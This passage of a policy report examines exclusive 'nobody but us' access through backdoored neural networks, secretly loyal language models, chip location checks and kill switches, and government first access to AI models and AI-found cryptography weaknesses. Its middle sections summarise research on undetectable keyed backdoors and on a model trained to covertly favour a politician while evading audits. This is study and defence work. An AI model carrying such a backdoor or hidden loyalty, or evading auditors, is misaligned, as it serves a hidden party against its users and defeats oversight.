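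A client could specify the algorithm and the data, verify that the trainer used both, and still get a backdoored model unless somebody vouched for the random numbers used in training. Users of Dual_EC_DRBG had a similar problem with Q, a point whose origin was unexplained. Goldwasser and colleagues mention the Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor as a precedent, but the comparison with NOBUS is this report's inference from how the keys work.

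These white-box backdoors are well hidden but not very exclusive. The lattice version adds the same secret pattern to every input, so anyone who compares one input before and after the change can recover the pattern. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also states that an outsider without the key can efficiently do better than the keyholder in this version. An agency using it could therefore keep the backdoor and the key secret and still not have NOBUS access.

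Bogdanov and colleagues' own design gives the keyholder a provable advantage in deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix, provided that inputs are whole numbers and later layers don't stretch or squash differences too much. The keyholder can alter any input while keeping the network's output nearly the same, which could help to get something past a detector. They define the backdoor's strength as the smallest difference in outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest that the keyholder ever gets. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the strength is at least about 2^(n/m)/√(nm), leaving out logarithmic factors and a term for the later layers. The statistical difference between backdoored and honest models is at most about √(m/n).

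With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the strength is around 10²⁷, but the difference could be as much as 0.1. Reducing the difference to 0.01 requires n to be 10,000 times m. The advantage over outsiders therefore grows much faster than the guarantee of secrecy. This design, too, adds one fixed pattern to every input.

| Backdoor | Applies to | Hidden from someone with the weights? | Can others copy it after seeing it used? |
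|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Language models | Often not | Yes |
| Signature (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any classifier | Not guaranteed | No |
| Random weights (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Networks with one hidden layer | Yes, if the assumptions hold | Yes |
| Random first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Some deep networks | Yes, up to a small statistical difference | Yes |

Kalavasis and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, get both properties through obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can read how it works. But Bogdanov and colleagues call the method far from practical. It also requires models without a backdoor to contain obfuscated circuits, and a buyer could refuse any model that contains them.

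Eggen and colleagues studied the networks most like those people use. They backdoored two standard image classifiers, ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer, and tried five defences, none of which removed the backdoor without making the model unusable. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the backdoor is undetectable. They also argue that all trained networks contain directions that an attacker can exploit, "implying such channels need not be planted, only identified". If so, the keyholder's access might not stay exclusive, because another attacker could identify them too.

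### Removal without detection

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that further training by a client may not remove a hidden backdoor at all. Any network has an equivalent version, of similar size, that gradient descent, the usual training method, does not change. Adding random noise to inputs works better, but only if the noise is larger than the change the trigger makes, and a trainer who knows the noise level can plan for it.

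Defenders have somewhat better prospects with language models, at least when the triggers are ordinary. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple detectors that use a model's internal activity to identify when a test backdoor is about to act. They score above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. It also cites specialised training that improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French institute Inria, studied models of one and eight billion parameters in which a trigger switched the output from English to French or German. Internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour.

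None of these experiments used a signature. A scanner that reconstructs trigger phrases would find none in a signature backdoor, so a defender would have to look for the signature check or detect the change in activity when the backdoor activates.

### What the signature protects

The signature gives only limited protection against copying. The definition of non-replicability does not cover exact repeats, so someone who intercepts a signed input may be able to send it again. Changing the name or amount on a signed loan application, however, would make the signature invalid.

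Anyone who steals the signing key gains the same access as its owner, as anyone who stole the secret number d would have with Dual_EC_DRBG. The owner can't revoke a stolen key in copies of the model that other people already have, because each copy contains the matching verification key.

Someone who can alter a model's weights can take over its backdoor without stealing the owner's key. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof of non-replicability considers a hypothetical attacker who generates a new pair of keys and puts the new verification key into the model. The attacker can then sign any input, and the original owner's signatures stop working. An intruder did much the same to Juniper's firewalls by changing Q, a constant in their random number generator.

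Banerjee and Aarne worry about a broader version of this attack, in which someone replaces a company's whole model with a poisoned one. They recommend signed records of each stage of development, along with checksums, which are short numbers computed from the weights that change if the weights do. These measures would expose a later swap, but they would not detect a backdoor that was already in the model when the company computed the checksum.

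### Secret loyalties and government models

Most writers on this subject want to prevent secret access. Banerjee and Aarne think foreign governments are the most likely attackers, but they also discuss company insiders, including executives who can override security controls. In their opening scenario, Chinese intelligence poisons an American coding model so that it adds subtle bugs to American software. Even if only China could trigger the model, the bugs would be ordinary flaws that anyone might find, as with any stockpiled vulnerability.

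Their gravest long-term concern is a secret loyalty, where a model serves someone's interests across many situations without a trigger. Kwon and colleagues call this party the principal in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. A loyalty doesn't need a key in the same way, because the principal benefits no matter who uses the model.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to be secretly loyal to one politician. The models encouraged extreme acts that favoured him or her, but only when the user already seemed to hold suitable extreme views. This behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. Auditors used five methods of questioning, with 30 responses per method for each model, and found nothing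 unless they knew who the politician was. Even then, the best method succeeded only 17% of the time on the main models. A separate monitor could pick out poisoned examples in the training data, though less precisely as they became rarer. An outside auditor who can only question the model would therefore probably miss a loyalty like this, while a developer who can inspect the training data has a better chance of finding it.

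The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* discusses who would check AI models for a hidden loyalty to the government itself. The agencies able to test models belong to the executive branch, which also buys from the AI companies and regulates them. The foundation argues that the access needed to test a model can also be used to shape it, and wants Congress to set up an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office. The paper gives no evidence that an official has planted such a loyalty. But its argument shows that the "us" in "nobody but us" could mean the country or only one administration, and access that only one administration controls might not serve the country.

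The closest thing to an official position concerns access by a company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. AP's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* reports that the company told an appeals court in April 2026 that it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is running on classified military networks. In the filing, the company also denied having a kill switch, according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026), and pointed out that the Pentagon can test models before deployment. Testing is useful, but it couldn't settle the question for a model in general, because the signature theorem shows that no amount of querying would reveal a well-made keyed backdoor.

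### Location checks and kill switches in chips

US export rules restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around them, and the office that enforces the rules has very few resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In May 2025 lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to include location verification technology in chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

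On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, citing American calls for chip tracking, summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and a few days later its security chief, David Reber, published a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He used the failed Clipper system as a warning and argued that built-in remote control would be a gift to hackers. Cryptographers have made a similar objection to mandated access.

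Supporters of the bill reply that verifying a chip's location doesn't require the power to turn it off. One method uses the delay in a chip's reply to a signal. Developers have demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026). Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip answers a server within 10 milliseconds, it can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. Delaying the reply can only make the chip look farther away. The chip also has to sign its answer with its own secret key, or another computer near the server could reply in its place.

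*The Chip Security Act*, published by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill of the same name, says the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". On its own, the clause doesn't ban kill switches.

Still, the reply is largely right about the technology. A thief with access to a location system would learn where chips are, but a thief with access to a kill switch could shut down data centres, including American ones if Nvidia put the same switch in the chips it sells at home. Exclusive access therefore matters far more for a kill switch. However, a location check can't prove to a customer in Beijing that the chip has no other hidden functions.

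The bill has become more flexible since 2025. It originally set a deadline of 180 days for location verification, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version a House committee passed in March 2026, which allows a year and accepts other mechanisms, including periodic inspections. Rehman objects that operators could move smuggled chips before an inspection they know is coming. A trade group that includes Nvidia called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing,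 and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

By November negotiators were discussing the bill as part of the annual defence act, which Congress nearly always passes. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had signalled support for the first time for a group of chip bills that committee lawmakers wanted in the act.

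## Government first access and secret AI findings, 2024 to December 2026

A government can have an AI capability to itself for a while if it sees a model or research finding before the public does, even without a hidden trigger or kill switch. In the United States, this first access began as safety testing. In August 2024, the AI Safety Institute, an office within NIST, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their major new models before and after release. The office later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The government added more agreements in May 2026 and gave the NSA a leading role the next month.

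### What the June 2026 order says

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order requires the NSA and other agencies to develop a classified way of measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

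The agencies must also design a "voluntary framework" for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development would qualify, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

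The order says much less about what the government may do with a model during those 30 days. Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality and use, but the order does not spell them out, and no clause limits the agencies to defensive work. Another section, which does have a defensive purpose, sets up a clearinghouse, with the NSA's participation, to find software flaws and distribute patches.

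The distinction matters because the NSA reportedly already had an offensive use for such models. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* is about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) adds that Anthropic's engineers were helping the agency build custom applications, but that it was unclear whether the NSA was using Mythos in live operations.

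Early government access isn't unusual. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, compares the order with the EU's AI Act, which also lets officials evaluate models and demand access to them. The EU's powers are set out in a published law, but the American threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot check which models meet it or why.

### How voluntary is it?

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected organisations and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. He used export-control powers, reportedly after learning that users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic could not easily tell which customers were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. Commerce restored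 access for trusted partners and foreign employees on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*.

This order shows what the government can do to a company that relies on its goodwill. As RUSI put it, "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded." But the order came under different legal powers from the testing framework, so it doesn't show that the framework is secretly compulsory.

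The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's approach, thinks the government still sees too little of companies' unreleased models. Companies use their newest models internally for months before release, and the institute estimates that in early 2026 these models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. The order's access provision applies to models that a developer plans to release, and the export controls named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so neither clearly covered a stronger successor used inside the company. The institute suggests extending the voluntary framework to such models, requiring companies to share them, or at least having companies report regularly on what the models can do.

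Its argument also points to a weakness in first access. The developer's staff always have the model before the government does, and a spy who steals it from the company may have it before the NSA too. Exclusive access therefore depends on the company's security as much as on the government's.

In August NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said the agency wanted "access to all the models". *Tim Kosiba* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the NSA was talking to developers as part of the voluntary programme, but that Kosiba didn't name them or confirm that any had shared an unreleased model. Access could mean using a company's hosted service or running a copy of the model on government computers.

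By December the NSA's actual role may have been larger than its official one. VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slowed them. Without naming sources, he also wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and he compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, the word "voluntary" in the June order describes only part of the system.

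### AI makes rediscovery cheaper

First access is worth less if others can soon find the same vulnerabilities. The 2017 estimates of how often vulnerabilities are rediscovered are probably too low now, because anyone with a good enough model can search the same code for the price of the computing.

In 2026, according to the blogger mithel, Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, after an earlier Anthropic model had found 22. That model and years of human scrutiny had missed all 271. If an intelligence agency was keeping any of them secret, it had lost the access they gave or soon would.

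The quality of such findings is harder to judge than their number. Anthropic reported that security contractors agreed with Mythos's severity ratings on 89% of 198 findings. Schneier (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, called this "impressive, but incomplete", because Anthropic had not said how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable. In tests of similar models, those that caught nearly every real bug also reported plausible-sounding flaws in code that had already been fixed. False alarms add work to the search, but an attacker can tolerate many of them to find one exploitable flaw.

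Nobody has measured how much AI raises the overall rate of rediscovery. If, for example, AI made outsiders five times as likely to find a flaw at any given moment, the flaw's chance of lasting five years would fall from RAND's 48% to about 3%. The NSA could also use AI to find replacements, so it wouldn't necessarily run out of flaws, but it would have less reason to call any one of them NOBUS.

Defenders should gain too, since manufacturers can search their software for vulnerabilities before they sell it. But ekr (2026) judges in a July draft in *AI security policy* that the situation currently favours attackers and may do so for some time.

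At a hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said that the AI model Mythos had broken into almost all of the country's classified systems in hours rather than weeks. He attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. exploringchatgpt's *Move Along, Nothing to See Here* also relays a milder version from an unnamed official, who told the Associated Press that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested the model together and that it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. That doesn't mean it could exploit them. Warner's account is secondhand, and neither version includes how much access to the systems the model had at the start. The milder version is easier to believe, given Schneier's warning that a reported flaw may not even be real.

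Even a large lead in AI may not last long. Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*, argues from the history of AI that "someone may get there first, but others catch up." Semafor put the best open-source models less than a year behind the leading ones. An order to withdraw an open model can have little effect on copies that people have already downloaded.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

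In 2026 AI models began to find weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. Such a weakness can affect thousands of products at once, and fixing it may mean replacing the encryption in all of them. By contrast, a flaw in Firefox affects one program, and its maker can fix it in days.

In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not say which systems the weaknesses affect, or that both had found the same weakness.

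VandeHei says the private talks began in the summer. In his account, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause.

Two unnamed people gave Reuters a similar account of the pauses, in a story that Geo News also ran as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). They said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. Google's came to a near standstill in November. But VandeHei thought it unclear whether every company had complied, and the joint statement doesn't mention a pause.

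On 2 December the NSA publicly urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, the newer standards built on different mathematics. The agency and two other government offices said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption in use, but told industry to upgrade quickly. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, connected the warning to papers Anthropic had published that week on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new standards. That explanation looks wrong, because in the joint statement three days later the companies wrote that the announcement referred to their own discoveries, and that these were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the new standards.

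The companies also said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

On 6 December, the day after the statement, Axios published VandeHei's article and Reuters reported that the NSA was considering rules for such research. The proposals would require people in the AI industry to hold government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit how far commercial users can search for weaknesses in encryption, and let the NSA see any significant code-breaking result first. The two unnamed sources said the agency had shown the proposals to the companies. Reuters could not establish whether the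 proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them, and the NSA did not respond to a request for comment.

### Is this NOBUS?

Neither the June order nor the companies' statement mentions NOBUS, so the term is used here as a comparison. Part of the comparison fits well because, by VandeHei's account, the labs lacked only the computing power to turn their progress into a working attack. Few organisations have that much computing power, as in Michael Hayden's supercomputer example. But no secret key protects a mathematical weakness, so others could catch up.

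The two separate discoveries also suggest that exclusivity would be hard to keep. If Anthropic and OpenAI found the same weakness, rediscovery took months at most. If they found different ones, at least two exist, and keeping one secret doesn't stop a rival from using the other. A foreign laboratory might need longer, though, because Anthropic and OpenAI have similar models and recruit from the same pool of researchers.

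The government's public warning on 2 December is the strongest evidence against calling this a NOBUS case. An agency that wants to keep exploiting a weakness does not normally tell the world to stop relying on the affected systems, because its targets hear the warning too. The NSA gave its warning about EternalBlue only after the exploit was stolen, whereas the 2 December warning came when no attack was publicly known to be in use.

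Still, a government can give this warning and keep much of the intelligence value. Foreign ministries and companies will take years to switch, and switching does not protect messages already recorded. Suppose an organisation needs its messages to stay secret for ten years and takes three years to change its encryption. The messages it sends just before the change is complete are safe only if nobody who recorded them gets a working attack within 13 years of the start of the change. The NSA can benefit from this delay, and so can its adversaries. Castro (2026) points out in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that the agency itself has warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now.

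It is therefore hard for outsiders to tell whether a flaw is being kept secret until it can be fixed or so that it can be exploited. Security researchers routinely wait for a fix before publishing a flaw, so that they don't help attackers. An agency that wants to exploit the flaw keeps it secret for as long as it provides access. With a browser bug, the difference becomes clear within weeks, depending on whether a patch comes out. With encryption, it may take until 2030, the deadline for federal agencies to finish moving to the new standards. The companies have not given a date for publishing their methods or said in their statement whether the NSA may use the findings to collect intelligence.

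So far this looks more like keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed than like NOBUS. The first look that Reuters described could change that, because it would also apply to future findings. If those included a weakness in the new standards, the NSA would know about it before the people who had just adopted them. Whether that amounted to NOBUS would depend on how quickly the agency had to tell everyone else, and none of the reported proposals includes a deadline.

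### Should the findings stay secret?

The case for secrecy is that once a method is public, every capable government and criminal group can immediately try it against banks and hospitals that have not yet upgraded. Upgrading takes time, but keeping the method secret for even two or three years would let the most important systems change over. Others may find the method eventually, but that is hardly a reason to publish it before those systems have had time to upgrade, only to upgrade them quickly.

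The threat of theft also supports a pause on the research, since spies cannot steal an attack that has not been developed. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the labs' work and use it to break encryption. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers. A company that cannot reliably keep out a foreign intelligence service has a weak case for deciding alone what to keep on its servers.

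OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed in a podcast released on 6 December that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and encryption "a little bit of special case". His support is notable because the restrictions would bind OpenAI, although the company also has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Washington.

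Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a co-author of the earlier proof about undetectable backdoors, argued in *Fortune* that week that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, according to the joint statement's summary. The two companies cited Goldwasser in defence of their testing, but Reuters' sources said the companies' own research was on hold at the time.

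The main question is how soon foreign laboratories could catch up. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause would have used up almost two-thirds of the American lead. But the estimates are of general ability, and a lab 90 days behind on ordinary tasks could be much further behind on code-breaking, particularly if it lacks the computing power. Soghoian's argument is strong against any plan to keep the mathematics secret permanently, but weaker against a delay of a year or two, which requires only a head start.

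Castro, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, argues that the restrictions would leave Americans more exposed because fewer researchers would be looking for weaknesses. He cites two precedents. The government presented the Clipper system as safe, and then Matt Blaze, a computer scientist outside the government, found a serious flaw in it. The harm from Dual_EC_DRBG included lost trust in the standards process. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that major companies and independent experts also say the controls would damage national security.

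This objection is most convincing for the new standards. People trust an encryption system because many capable researchers have tried to break it and failed, and the lattice systems have had less of this testing than the older ones. Anthropic said that its lattice results left it "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind two of the standards over the long run, though it saw no practical break. It published those results on 30 November, during the reported pause, so either the work was already finished or the pause had exceptions. If the rules stopped such research, American companies would lose permission to test the new encryption with their best tools while the world was adopting it.

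Representative Thomas Massie suspects that the NSA's motive is to guard its own access. No public evidence shows this, and the December warning counts against it. But the agency gave similar assurances about Dual_EC_DRBG, and the people best placed to check its motives this time would need clearances from the same government. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers could even have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.
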